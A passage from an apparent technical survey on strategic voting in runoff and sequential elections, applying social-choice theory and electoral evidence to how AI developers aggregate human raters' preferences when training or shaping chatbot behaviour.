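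With 100 raters, the dictator's choice achieves a hundredth of the best possible result. Rescaling weights would not help here, because the raters already value their best response at 1 and their worst at about 0.

Methods that use chance are harder to rule out. Random dictatorship, for example, picks a rater at random and follows that person's preferences. It is strategyproof because a rater's report matters only if that rater is picked, and an honest report then gets them their favourite. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that it can do badly with an example in which each of k raters has a different favourite that nobody else values, but all have the same second choice. Random dictatorship always picks one of the favourites, worth 1 in total, when the shared second choice would be worth almost k.

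Their proof for lotteries has a gap, however, because it treats every strategyproof lottery as a mixture of dictators and rules with only two possible winners. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) points out that a strategyproof rule can depend on one voter without being a dictatorship. For example, it can toss a coin between that voter's top two options. Applied to a random rater in the example above, this rule picks the shared second choice half the time and achieves about half the best total, however many raters there are. The gap closes if the developer also requires that a response never be chosen when everyone prefers another. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) explains that, at least among rules that use rankings, only lotteries over dictators are strategyproof and meet this condition. Even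 without the condition, the bound probably holds for lotteries that use only rankings, because one could move the shared option further down every rater's list, where the lottery would seldom pick it.

The number of options also matters. The example gives every rater a private favourite, so it needs more responses than raters. With only three options, many voters and scores from 0 to 1, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that a strategyproof lottery can guarantee more than 60% of the best total. By comparison, 1/k would be 0.1% with a thousand voters. Their guarantees weaken as the number of options grows, and a chatbot has unlimited possible responses, so the 1/k bound is relevant to RLHF in principle.

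But "worst case" means that at least one set of preferences produces this result, and a designer should ask whether real raters resemble it. They would have to disagree completely about what is best, agree almost completely about what is second best, and find everything else nearly worthless. In the first section's example, 75 raters wanted blunt advice and 25 wanted gentle advice. If all care equally, following the majority satisfies 75% of them, while a random dictatorship satisfies 62.5% on average. That is five-sixths of the best result, compared with a hundredth in the worst case.

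Wojtowicz and colleagues used people's recorded choices in four areas to calculate the loss from random dictatorship. One source was the Community Alignment dataset, in which people compared chatbot responses; the calculation used 2,387 of them. The majority margin in the table is the average difference between the share of people who chose the more popular option and the share who chose the less popular one.

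| Type of choice | Welfare lost compared with the best policy | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

For the chatbot data, a 1/k bound would allow a loss of 99.96%. The calculated loss was 26%, which is still large, and it was higher in areas where people were more evenly divided. These figures depend on preferences that the researchers estimated from choices they assumed were sincere, and on comparing how strongly different people care. They also cover only one strategyproof method, and another might lose less. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median-based method that is approximately strategyproof and avoids the bound, as long as the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently.

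## What changes when there is a second round

When a majority vote between two options is final, no voter has a reason to misreport. If the winner then faces a third option, a voter can get a better final result by voting for the option they like less. Theorists have worked out when this happens in committees and elections. Applying their results to AI training is an inference, because the theorists assume that voters care which option wins and have some idea of how others will vote.

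### Two majority votes in a row

Suppose a panel is settling one principle for a chatbot. It first chooses between two drafts, A and B, and then decides whether the winning draft should replace the current text, C. The panel has three equal groups, which rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB.

If everyone votes sincerely, A beats B with the support of the ABC and CAB groups. C then beats A, so the ABC group gets its last choice. If the ABC group instead votes for B in the first contest, B wins and then beats C, so the group gets its second choice.

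Each vote would be strategyproof alone, but the two together are not. The first ballot is between A and B, and the winner faces C. A would lose to C and B would beat C, so the first vote effectively decides whether C or B wins overall. The ABC group prefers B to C, so it should vote for B in the first round even though it prefers A.

Voting theorists call this kind of reasoning sophisticated voting, a term that the game theorist Robin Farquharson made popular in 1969. McKelvey and Niemi (1978), in *A multistage game representation of sophisticated voting for binary procedures*, described it as a game with several stages. Voters work out who would win each possible last vote, treat the vote before it as a choice between those winners, and continue back to the start. Doing this for every order in which the panel could take the three options gives these results:

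| First contest | Winner meets | Result if everyone votes sincerely | Result if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| A against C | B | B | A |
| B against C | A | A | C |

Whoever sets the order can choose the winner in either case, but has to know whether the panel will look ahead.

The order matters this much because the panel's preferences form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Often, though, there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others head to head. If the number of voters is odd and none is indifferent between any two options, a panel that looks ahead elects the Condorcet winner whatever the order.

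However, this protection depends on everyone looking ahead. Suppose two people rank CAB, two rank BAC and one ranks ACB, and A meets B first. A is the Condorcet winner and wins if all five are sincere. But if one CAB voter switches to B in the first contest, B wins it 3 to 2 and then loses to C 3 to 2. One strategic voter can therefore give sincere voters a reason to become strategic too, because the BAC voters would have to vote against B, their favourite, in the first contest to prevent this.

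Osborne (2025) notes in *Sequential pairwise voting* that under some sequences of two-way votes, strategic voters who look ahead can still end up with an option that all of them like less than some other option. This cannot happen when the votes eliminate the options one after another, as they do here.

### Compromising

Suppose 100 raters use a two-round runoff to choose among three responses. The table shows two sets of preferences, and each gives some raters a different reason to misreport.

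| | Compromising example | Pushover example |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who rank ABC | 35 | 45 |
| Raters who rank BAC | 16 | 14 |
| Raters who rank BCA | 16 | 14 |
| Raters who rank CBA | 33 | 27 |
| First choices for A, B and C | 35, 32, 33 | 45, 28, 27 |
| Sincere result | A beats C, 51–49 | B beats A, 55–45 |

In the first example, the 33 CBA raters get C, their favourite, into the second round, where it loses to A, their last choice. If two of them name B instead, B goes through with 34 votes to C's 31 and beats A by 65 to 35. One switch would be enough, since B would then lead C by 33 to 32.

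This tactic is called compromising, which means voting for a less-liked but stronger option to keep out a worse one. These raters give up little by doing it because C was going to lose anyway. The result also suits most of the panel, since 65 of the 100 raters prefer B to A. B beats both A and C head to head, but it is eliminated in the first round when everyone votes sincerely.

### Pushover

In the second example, A leads the first round but loses to B in the second. A would have beaten C by 59 to 41, so A's supporters would prefer to face C. If two ABC raters name C in the first round, the votes are A 43, C 29 and B 28. B is eliminated, the two raters switch back to A in the second round, and A wins. Helping a weak rival reach the second round is called pushover.

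The same strategy works less well under instant runoff, where each rater submits only one ranking. A rater who ranks C first to eliminate B also votes for C over A in the final. Each false ballot moves one vote from A to C, so nine of them erase A's lead of 18. In a two-round runoff, these raters can vote for A in the final.

| ABC raters who put C first | Two-round runoff | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|
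| 0 | B wins | B wins |
| 2 to 8 | A wins | A wins |
| 10 to 16 | A wins | C wins |
| 18 to 22 | B wins | B wins |
| 24 or more | C wins | C wins |

The table leaves out numbers that would produce a tie. A fresh vote roughly doubles the range in which pushover succeeds, but the strategy still fails if too many people try it. With 18 pushers, A drops out in the first round. With 24, C wins an outright majority, so A's supporters have elected their last choice. A fresh vote doesn't help raters who compromise, because a CBA rater who puts B above C really does prefer B to A and does not need to take anything back.

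Pushover also requires more knowledge. The raters have to know that C is close behind B, that A would lose to B but beat C, and that A can spare the votes. They also have to hope their opponents don't respond. If just one CBA rater responds to the two pushers by naming B, B leads C by 29 to 28 and reaches the second round.

### How more support can make an option lose

Pushover is possible under instant runoff because the rule is not monotonic. Under a monotonic rule, the winner still wins if some voters move it up their ballots and nothing else changes.

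Suppose two of the 45 ABC raters submit the ranking CAB. A has 43 first places, B goes out, and A beats C by 57 to 43. If these two raters instead move A to the top of their ballots, A has 45 first places but loses, because C goes out instead of B, and B beats A by 55 to 45.

Pushover under instant runoff is the same failure in reverse, since A's supporters help A by ranking it lower. The two-round runoff has this fault too, and it also lets raters misreport in ways that a single ranking doesn't allow. With 10 to 16 pushers, A wins only because those raters vote for C in the first round and against C in the second.

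Non-monotonicity can cause problems even when everyone reports their preferences sincerely. A developer might improve a response, rerun the process and see the response lose because more people now rank it first.

### Duverger's hypothesis

These examples show that a voter can gain by misreporting when everyone else is sincere. In a real election, each voter also has to consider what other strategic voters will do. An equilibrium is a set of votes in which no voter could do better by changing only their own vote.

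In the 1950s, the French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued that plurality elections favour two parties, while runoffs favour several. Under plurality, a vote for the third-strongest candidate seems wasted. With a runoff, people can vote for their favourite in the first round and unite against a common opponent in the second. Game theorists developed this into Duverger's hypothesis, which predicts that at least three candidates will attract votes in the first round. If it holds, adding a second round is a way to get sincere answers in the first.

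Bouton (2013), in *A Theory of Strategic Voting in Runoff Elections*, showed that runoffs also have equilibria in which only two candidates receive any votes, and that sincere voting is not always an equilibrium. In his main model, a majority of voters prefer both A and B to C but disagree about which of the two is better. The others support C. The number of voters varies randomly around an average, and a new set of voters turns up for the second round. C could therefore win the second round by chance, although most people oppose it.

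A single vote matters only when the result is as close as it can be. In this model, if two camps expect shares s and t of the vote, the chance that they finish level falls roughly in line with

exp(−n × (√s − √t)²)

The closer the expected shares are, the more slowly this chance falls as n grows. Voters in a large electorate can therefore focus on the most likely way their vote could be decisive.

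Suppose everyone who opposes C is going to vote for B, and C has a share c. A vote for A helps only if A reaches the second round, which is possible only if almost nobody else votes. The probability of that falls like exp(−n). A vote for B helps if B is one vote short of a majority and C would then win the second round. This requires B and C to come out level in both rounds, so its probability falls like exp(−2n × (√(1 − c) − √c)²). The second probability is larger whenever c is above about 6.7%, so A's supporters vote for B, and the expectation that nobody will vote for A is self-fulfilling.

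By the same reasoning, it is also an equilibrium for everyone who opposes C to vote for A. In one of these two equilibria, the Condorcet winner receives no votes.

### When sincere voting is an equilibrium

Bouton gives two numerical examples in which C has 44% support. In the first, A's supporters make up 30% of voters and B's 26%. If everyone votes sincerely, A and B will probably be close, and a vote is most likely to matter by deciding which of them faces C in the second round. Either one would probably beat C, so their supporters can safely vote for their favourites, and sincere voting is an equilibrium.

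In the second example, A has 38% and B has 18%. B is now unlikely to catch A. A vote is more likely to matter by giving A a majority in the first round, which avoids an upset in the second. B's supporters do better by switching to A, so sincere voting is not an equilibrium.

This second result depends on a small difference in rates (the number that multiplies −n in the formula): 0.0369 for a tie between A and B, and 0.0364 for A just missing a majority and then losing to C. By these rates alone, the second event would be more than 100 times likelier with 10,000 voters, but only about 5% likelier with 100. In a panel of 100 raters, how much each person cares about the different results could easily matter more than that 5%. In the first example, a tie between A and B is already thousands of times likelier than the alternative with 100 voters. Under this theory, then, raters on a small panel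 have a strong reason to be sincere if the panel is evenly divided, and only a weak reason to be insincere if it is unevenly divided.

Two-candidate equilibria exist in both of Bouton's examples. When A and B are evenly matched, voters might vote sincerely or might all back one of them, depending on how they expect each other to vote. Published polls or interim results could influence which happens.

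### Uncertainty about the second round

Suppose the same people vote in both rounds and none change their minds. If B is one vote short of a majority in the first round, B is certain to beat C in the second, because every remaining vote from A's supporters goes to B. B's supporters therefore gain nothing from a first-round majority. Bouton finds that in this case the equilibria with two candidates disappear under the usual 50% threshold.

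They return if there is enough uncertainty about the second round, and a few new voters joining those from the first can create enough. If B has only just missed a majority, the electorate must be more evenly split than people thought, so the newcomers could easily tip the second vote to C. A cost or delay in holding a second round can have the same effect, because voters then prefer to finish in the first.

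### What happens with every kind of preference

Bouton's main model includes only three types of voter. Bouton and Gratton (2015), in *Majority runoff elections*, allow every ranking of the three candidates and every strength of preference. They also require an equilibrium to survive small errors in what voters expect, such as those in an opinion poll.

If each candidate always has some chance of winning a second round, there are three equilibria in which only two candidates receive votes, one for each pair. If the chance of an upset disappears as the electorate grows, at least two of these equilibria remain. Equilibria in which all three candidates receive votes exist only for some sets of preferences, and even then some people don't vote for their favorite.

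Fully sincere voting is never an equilibrium in this richer setting. A vote is most likely to matter by giving the front-runner a majority, which avoids a second round against the runner-up. Anyone who prefers the front-runner to the runner-up should therefore vote for the front-runner, even if their favourite is running third. With every ranking present in the electorate, some voters are always in this position.

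In one of Bouton and Gratton's examples, this behaviour eliminates S, the most widely acceptable of three candidates. In head-to-head votes, S would beat R by 65% to 35% and W by 51% to 49%. If everyone voted sincerely, the first round would be W 40%, S 35% and R 25%, and S would win the second. In equilibrium, however, the 20% who rank S first, R second and W last vote for R to stop W. Another 4%, who like W slightly more than S, vote for S because it has a better chance against R. The first round becomes R 45%, W 36% and S 19%, and W, the last choice of the voters who switched to R, is likely to win the second.

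By contrast, Niou (2001) concluded in *Strategic Voting under Plurality and Runoff Rules* that strategic voting under runoff ensures victory for the Condorcet winner. The conclusions probably differ because of how well voters coordinate. In Bouton and Gratton's example, no voter acting alone can save S from defeat, but a large group could if its members changed their votes together. They note that earlier theorists who allowed such group changes also found that the Condorcet winner always won.

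### Why pushover is fragile

Pushover fails Bouton and Gratton's test. If the front-runner might win outright, its supporters should vote for it. If the only close contest is for second place, a vote for the front-runner is useless, and every strategic supporter should help choose its opponent. But if they all do so, the front-runner gets no votes and loses its lead.

Pushover could persist only if the two situations were equally likely. Bouton and Gratton construct such a case, with expected vote shares of 28%, 24.451% and 47.549%. If the 24.451% share fell even slightly, many of the voters using pushover would go back to voting for their favourite.

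Pushover becomes possible again if most people vote sincerely whatever happens. A front-runner needs more than a third of the first-round votes, and in this equilibrium only its sincere supporters provide them. So

share of voters who are sincere × share who prefer the front-runner > 1/3

In the example of 100 raters, 45 prefer A, so at least 74% of those 45 would have to be sincere. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Bouton and Gratton conclude that pushover is unlikely in large elections, where nobody has precise enough information, but concede that a small committee might have that information. This exception matters for AI developers, who may use panels of five or ten people.

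### When groups decide together

In these models, each voter acts alone. *Group-based Voting in Multicandidate Elections* (Bouton and Ogden, 2017) instead assumes that like-minded voters follow whatever plan is best for their group. Nobody in the model knows how many members of each group will turn out. When a majority is divided between A and B, there is never both an equilibrium where everyone votes sincerely and one where only two candidates receive votes, so the model often makes a single prediction.

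Under either plurality or runoff, a group whose favourite is the weaker of A and B votes sincerely if

W / Y ≥ (U − S) / F

W is how much the group prefers its first choice to its second, and Y is how much it prefers its second to its last. U is the chance of defeating C if the majority unites behind one candidate, S is the same chance if everyone is sincere, and F is the chance that the group's favourite wins if everyone is sincere. The right-hand side compares the group's gains and losses from uniting.

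Take the division of 30% for A, 26% for B and 44% for C, and suppose each group's turnout is equally likely to be anywhere from nobody to everybody. For the B group, the condition works out as follows:

| | Plurality | Two-round runoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of defeating C if the majority unites (U) | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| Chance of defeating C if everyone is sincere (S) | 42.6% | 51.3% |
| Chance that B wins if everyone is sincere (F) | 17.1% | 20.9% |
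| Lowest W / Y at which the B group is sincere | 1.18 | 0.55 |

A group that cares equally about the two gaps would abandon B under plurality but support it in a runoff. Bouton and Ogden prove more generally that whenever sincere voting is an equilibrium under plurality, it is also one under runoff, but the reverse is not true. Duverger was therefore right, at least in this model, that a second round encourages sincere voting, but it does not guarantee it.

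Bouton and Ogden find that letting a third candidate into the second round makes first-round voting less sincere than in an ordinary runoff, because the majority could divide again in the second round. They also find that, under plurality, sincere voting stops being an equilibrium if the groups split into enough parts that decide separately. So a designer should not assume that raters who work alone will be more sincere than an organised group.

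### Shortlisting principles or responses for an AI model

Suppose a developer asks raters to vote on several versions of a principle, or several responses to a contested prompt, and puts the top two to a second vote. It then matters whether the first vote can decide the outcome on its own and who makes the final choice.

If a majority in the first vote is enough for adoption, raters may fear the result of a second stage, especially if a new sample of people or the developer's staff will decide it. They then have a reason to concentrate their first-round votes on two versions. The developer would see almost no support for the third version and might wrongly conclude that few people wanted it. Asking the same raters again would reduce this pressure, but it would also make the second result easier to predict, which helps anyone considering pushover.

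Other processes always send two versions to a second stage, however many votes the leader gets, so nobody can avoid that stage by voting for a compromise in the first. But these processes also remove the prospect of an outright win, which keeps the leader's supporters from pushover in Bouton's model. If 45 of 100 raters are sure that their favourite will make the shortlist, they can use spare votes to choose its opponent. The theorems do not cover a process without a first-round threshold, but by the same logic it is more exposed to pushover than an ordinary runoff.

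The last steps of the Habermas Machine follow this pattern, because the top-ranked revision is always compared with the earlier winner. Someone who prefers the earlier statement could rank the weakest revision first, so that the earlier statement is easier to defend. In a group of five, one false ranking might be enough. The person would have to know about the final comparison in advance and guess which revision the others would reject. The organisers did not report anyone doing this.

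A developer might put a constitution's principles to the vote one at a time. In *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, Xia, Conitzer and Lang model this as a series of yes-or-no votes, held in an order fixed in advance, among voters who know one another's preferences. Suppose the first vote is on whether a chatbot should discuss elections at all, and the second is on whether it may give its own opinion. Someone who wants neutral discussion, but prefers silence to opinions, should vote against discussion if they expect the second vote to allow opinions.

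That vote is hard to call a misreport, because the person's preference on the first question depends on the answer to the second. The developer could make it clear what a sincere answer is by asking participants to rank the three complete policies: silence, neutral discussion, and discussion with opinions. But with three possible results, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

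## How often people vote strategically in runoff elections

Evidence on how often people vote strategically comes from political elections and from laboratory games in which researchers pay participants according to who wins. None of it comes from AI training. The estimates range from under 5% of voters to over 80%, partly because researchers counted different things.

### Strategic voters and misaligned votes

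Voters who always choose their favourite often cast the same vote as voters who first check whether their favourite can win. Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, therefore distinguish strategic voters, who choose as if their own vote will decide the result, from misaligned votes, which are votes for anyone other than the voter's favourite. In their model, only strategic voters cast misaligned votes, but most have no reason to because their favourite is already a serious contender. Strategic voters are willing to misreport their preferences, but they only do so when they cast a misaligned vote.

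They estimated both quantities for Japanese general elections held under plurality by comparing how similar places voted. Suppose one liberal town is in a mostly liberal district and another is in a mostly conservative district, and each district has a liberal, a centrist and a conservative candidate. If everyone votes sincerely, the two towns should vote alike, but their results will differ if many people in the second town choose the centrist because they think the liberal cannot win. The size of such differences across many districts gives a range for the share of strategic voters.

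That range was 63.4% to 84.9%, while the range for misaligned votes was only 1.4% to 4.2%. The published abstract describes the second range as a share of strategic voters. A 2010 draft described a range of 2.4% to 5.5% the same way, but its main text shows that this was a share of all voters. On either reading of the published range, fewer than one voter in twenty cast a misaligned vote.

The high figure is an inference from a model. It depends on demographic data predicting people's preferences reasonably well, and on everyone in a district having the same beliefs about the candidates' chances. The low figure is closer to what earlier studies measured, which the draft gives as 3% to 17%.

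Even a few misaligned votes can change who wins. In the draft's simulation of fully sincere voting, one party gained 17 to 40 of 175 seats and another lost 20 to 45, because many districts had narrow margins.

If hardly anyone misreports in a developer's pilot, the participants may be sincere by habit, or they may be strategic people whose favourites were strong and who so had no reason to misreport. Only the strategic people would start misreporting if the developer added an option that split their side's support.

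### A laboratory election with five candidates

In a laboratory, researchers can assign preferences instead of inferring them. *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010) reports on 23 sessions with 734 participants, nearly all students, in Paris, Lille and Montreal. Most sessions had 21 voters, and six had about 63.

Five candidates stood on a line from 0 to 20: A at 1, B at 6, C at 10, D at 14 and E at 19. The researchers gave each participant a position on the line and paid them 20 euros or Canadian dollars, minus the distance between that position and the winner's. A person at position 11 would get 19 if C won and 10 if A won. Everyone knew that the voters were spread evenly along the line, but nobody could communicate. Each group voted four times under one rule, seeing the full results after each election, and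 then switched to another rule with new positions. The payments were based on one election, drawn at random at the end.

The table shows how often each of four predictions matched people's votes. For runoffs, it covers only the first round. The first prediction is that a voter is sincere and picks the nearest candidate. The second is that a voter is strategic and picks the candidate with the highest expected payment, given roughly correct beliefs about how the others will vote. The last two are rules of thumb, in which a voter looks only at the two or three candidates with the most votes and picks the nearest of those.

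| Prediction | Plurality, first election | Plurality, fourth election | Two-round runoff, first election | Two-round runoff, fourth election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 69% | 45% | 74% | 55% |
| Strategic | 54% | 87% | 54% | 63% |
| Nearest of top two | 50% | 80% | 43% | 67% |
| Nearest of top three | 68% | 67% | 64% | 76% |

By the fourth election, 55% of plurality votes and 45% of first-round runoff votes went to someone other than the voter's nearest candidate. People voted somewhat more sincerely in the runoff than under plurality, as Duverger expected, but they became less sincere under both rules as they gained experience.

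The strategic theory describes votes well under plurality but not in runoffs, where people are best described as choosing the nearest of the top three candidates. Under the theory, only 574 of the 2,936 first-round runoff votes had a single best choice, compared with 1,968 votes under plurality. In most of the other runoff cases, the vote was too unlikely to affect the result for one candidate to be the best choice. Yet about 1,000 of the runoff votes were insincere, so at least 400 insincere votes were cast when there was no single best choice. People seem to have abandoned weak candidates routinely, whether or not doing so could help them.

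The second rounds show how often voters simply made mistakes. With two candidates left, nobody could gain by misreporting, but 5% of votes still went to the candidate who would pay the voter less, and another 1% were spoiled. In the earlier compromising example, two switches among 100 raters were enough to change the winner, and with an error rate of 5%, those switches would be indistinguishable from mistakes.

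### When the best vote is counterintuitive

The most informative cases are those where the sincere vote and the best strategic vote differ. The table shows how often participants in these cases cast the strategic vote.

| Voter's position | Plurality | Two-round runoff |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme (0–3 or 17–20) | 80% of 439 cases | 74% of 43 cases |
| Moderate (4–7 or 13–16) | 54% of 147 cases | 19% of 91 cases |
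| Central (8–12) | 50% of 56 cases | 54% of 13 cases |

An extreme voter usually had to give up on A or E, who never won, and vote for a stronger candidate. This is ordinary compromising, and most people did it under both rules.

Moderate voters in a runoff faced a harder problem. A voter at position 7, for example, would earn 19 if B won, 17 if C won and 13 if D won. C was expected to win any second round it reached, while B and D had even chances against each other, which would earn the voter 16 on average. The voter should therefore have chosen C in the first round, even though B was closer to them and had a good chance of reaching the second. Fewer than one in five moderates made this kind of strategic choice.

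Across all positions, participants made the strategic choice in 78% of the plurality cases and 38% of the runoff cases. Much of this gap arises because moderates account for 62% of the runoff cases but only 23% of the plurality cases. If the runoff cases had the same mix of positions as the plurality cases, the runoff figure would be about 60%. There were few runoff cases, and the same people voted several times, but it is plausible that people readily abandon a favourite who is obviously weak and seldom abandon a strong one because of what would happen in the next round. Pushover requires at least as much foresight as abandoning a strong favourite, and voters must also be willing to vote for somebody they don't want.

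Older experiments on committees also found limited strategic voting. As Van der Straeten and colleagues describe it, Herzberg and Wilson (1988) had groups take a series of votes in a fixed order and varied the length of the series. Most decisions were sincere, and participants looked ahead relatively rarely. Herzberg and Wilson had expected longer series to steadily reduce strategic behaviour, but it was most frequent at a middling level of complexity. Eckel and Holt (1989) found that committee members voted more strategically when they repeated the task and knew one another's preferences, but still less than the researchers had expected. These committees resemble the panel that chose between drafts A and B before comparing the winner with C, so the theory that assumes everyone looks ahead is probably a poor guide to such a panel's first attempt.

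### Approval voting and instant runoff

Six of the sessions in the five-candidate experiment also used approval voting, where the strategic rule is simple. A voter should approve every candidate they prefer to the expected winner, and approve the expected winner only if they prefer that candidate to the main challenger. This rule predicted 87% of decisions about whether to approve a candidate, and was almost as accurate in the first election as in the fourth.

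But the participants hardly ever misreported the order of their preferences. Voters approved the candidate they liked less and withheld approval from the one they liked more in only 1.5% of the possible pairs. They acted strategically by choosing where to draw the line between approved and unapproved candidates, which a sincere approval ballot leaves open. A developer could therefore see a lot of strategic behaviour under approval voting without anyone claiming to prefer a worse response to a better one.

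Instant runoff, by contrast, is very difficult to vote strategically under. *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting* (Dellis and Kröger, 2024) describes a leading argument for adopting it in political elections, which is that the rule is too complex for people to vote strategically, so they would vote sincerely. Four sessions of the five-candidate experiment used this rule, under the name of the single transferable vote. Participants ranked 91% of candidate pairs in their true order of preference, and Van der Straeten and colleagues conclude that they voted sincerely.

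That conclusion needs some care, because 91% is less impressive than it looks beside the plurality figures. A ballot filled in at random would get half the pairs right, whereas a random plurality vote would match the sincere prediction only a fifth of the time. The 91% figure works out at about 0.8 reversed pairs per ballot, so a large share of ballots could contain at least one false ordering. The proportion of pairs in the true order also fell from 96% in the first election to 88% in the fourth, and only 84 people used this rule. The researchers did not calculate the best strategic ballot because doing so was too complicated, so it is unclear whether any of the reversals were deliberate or useful.

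Sincere voting did not elect the most broadly acceptable candidate either. C, the Condorcet winner, won 79% of the approval elections, 54% of the two-round runoffs and 49% of the plurality elections. It lost all 16 instant-runoff elections because the votes transferred from A and E went to B and D, and none went to C in the middle.

### A divided majority in the laboratory

Participants in the five-candidate experiment knew exactly how preferences were distributed, which voters and raters rarely do. In *Run-off Elections in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Gallego and colleagues (2022) gave participants less information. As in Bouton's theory of runoffs, the majority opposed to C was divided between A and B. The researchers drew each person's preferences at random using known probabilities, so participants knew the likely size of each group but not the actual size.

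They found strong pressure to coordinate on a limited number of candidates under both plurality and the two-round runoff. In some cases it was stronger under plurality, as their theory predicts. The two systems differed only slightly in who won and how well participants did, and most of these differences were not statistically significant.

The 2019 working paper put more emphasis on the similarity between the rules. It reported similar levels of coordination even where sincere voting was an equilibrium only in the runoff, and suggested that participants were somewhat irrational in focusing too much on the first round. The published article puts more emphasis on the difference between the rules and is the better guide to the results. In both versions, many people compromised in the first round of a runoff. If some of them did so when the second round already protected them, a developer cannot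 rely on raters to answer sincerely just because a later stage makes it safe.

### Surveys of presidential elections

The largest body of field evidence also indicates that a second round does not make people stick to weak favourites. Aguirre Fernández (2025), in *Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff*, uses voter surveys to compare presidential elections. The 2023 conference version covers 51 elections in 20 countries between 1988 and 2021, with 74,063 respondents. It reports that voters strategically abandon weak favourites at least as often in the first round of runoffs as in plurality elections and, if anything, more often.

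The comparison is only weak evidence of what would happen if a country changed its voting rule, because countries that use runoffs may also differ in their parties, history and number of candidates.

Plutowski, Weitz-Shapiro and Winters (2021), in *Voter Beliefs and Strategic Voting in Two-Round Elections*, looked for four types of strategic voting in a nationwide survey about Brazil's 2018 presidential election, which had 13 candidates in the first round. Voters moved from weak candidates to strong ones at about the rate found in single-round elections elsewhere. The survey found little evidence of the other types, including moves from a strong candidate to a weak one, as in pushover. Voters' confidence in their own predictions of the result strongly predicted whether they voted strategically.

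In the similar case of the 2002 French presidential election, some observers thought pushover had occurred. Bouton and Gratton report that the political scientist André Blais found strategic voting but no pushover in survey data.

Surveys could miss a tactic that few people use or that respondents are reluctant to admit. Still, the survey results from both countries agree with the laboratory result for moderate voters and with the theoretical argument that pushover is hard to sustain in a large electorate.

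### Third-placed candidates in Brazil and Italy

Some researchers have tried to isolate the effect of the rule by comparing places just above and just below a legal threshold, a method called regression discontinuity design. These places should be similar in most other ways, so a sudden difference in results at the threshold is probably due to the rule.

Brazilian municipalities with more than 200,000 voters elect their mayors by runoff, and smaller ones use plurality. Fujiwara (2011), in *A regression discontinuity test of strategic voting and duverger's law*, found that plurality causes voters to abandon the third-placed candidate and vote for one of the top two. This was more pronounced in close elections, and differences in the number of candidates, their parties or their observable characteristics could not explain the effect.

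By contrast, Bordignon, Nannicini and Tabellini (2016) used a similar design in Italy and found no effect on the combined vote share of the top two, according to the 2019 working paper. The working paper also notes that a general difficulty in such studies is that parties and candidates, as well as voters, respond to an electoral rule. A vote share reflects both who stood and how people chose among them. Parties in the two countries may have responded differently, which could explain the conflicting results.

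The Brazilian result and the survey evidence from 20 countries could both be right, though they seem to conflict. In the five-candidate experiment, votes concentrated on two candidates under plurality and on three under the runoff. A third-placed candidate in a runoff can keep their own supporters and also attract people who have given up on the fourth and fifth candidates, so their share can rise even if just as many people desert their favourites as under plurality. A developer who adds a second stage may therefore preserve support for a third response without making first-stage answers sincere, since some of that support may come from people who liked another response better.

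### French voters who stay with a third candidate

French parliamentary and local elections show how people vote when a third candidate has little chance. The top two candidates in the first round always qualify for the second, and a third also qualifies if more than 12.5% of registered citizens voted for them. The second round is held a week later, and whoever gets the most votes wins. With three candidates, it is therefore a plurality election in which voters have already seen the first-round results.

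*Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2018) compares races in which the third candidate narrowly qualified for the runoff with races in which the third candidate narrowly missed out. The data cover 7,257 races from the parliamentary elections since 1978 and the local elections of 2011 and 2015. When a third candidate took part, the share of registered citizens who voted for any candidate rose by 7.8 percentage points, and the share who voted for one of the top two fell by 6.9 points.

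Together, these changes imply that the third candidate received votes from about 14.7% of registered citizens. Without that candidate, roughly half of these voters, whom Pons and Tricaud call loyals, would have abstained or cast a blank or invalid vote. The other half, called switchers, would have voted for one of the top two. Since a third candidate right at the threshold had 12.5% in the first round, voters did not generally abandon third candidates, although new supporters from eliminated candidates could have replaced some who left.

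Perhaps these voters thought the third candidate could still win. To test this, the researchers added up the first-round votes for each candidate's political camp and looked at races where the third candidate's camp was well behind. When it trailed each of the top two by at least five points, the third candidate never finished first or second in the races near the threshold, but the top two still lost 8.8 points between them. When it trailed by at least ten points, they lost 13.2, though this estimate comes from only 107 races. Pons and Tricaud conclude that a large fraction of voters are expressive, meaning they value voting for their preferred candidate, apart from any effect on the result.

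In races where the third candidate was to the left or right of both leaders and had less support in their camp than either, the third candidate's presence in the runoff lowered the ideologically closer leader's chance of winning by 19.2 percentage points, from about 66%. The closer leader was probably the Condorcet winner, so a majority of voters lost out, including most of the third candidate's own supporters. The size of this effect is uncertain. Its standard error gives a 95% range of roughly 2 to 37 points, and one alternative calculation produced a statistically insignificant 10 points.

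Parties did some of the coordinating that voters did not. When the third candidate shared a political orientation with one of the top two, party agreements usually led the third candidate to withdraw. Withdrawal was rare when the third candidate's orientation differed from both. The races with three candidates are therefore mostly those in which parties had not coordinated on their voters' behalf.

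### Why the estimates differ

Survey estimates of misaligned voting are usually below 20%, according to Pons and Tricaud, while the rate in the five-candidate experiment reached 45% in runoffs and 55% under plurality. The surveys have two known biases that work in opposite directions. Some people falsely claim to have voted for the winner, which can make them look strategic if they named a different favourite. Others change their stated preference to match their vote, which makes a strategic vote look sincere.

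Laboratory experiments avoid these problems by assigning participants' preferences, but this also makes strategic voting more attractive. Every participant had a precise ranking of five candidates, with a payment attached to each place. Van der Straeten and colleagues suggest that many real voters may have one favourite and be roughly indifferent among the rest, which gives them little reason to compromise. They also give the large number of candidates and the chance to learn from immediate repetition as possible reasons for the high rates of strategic voting they found.

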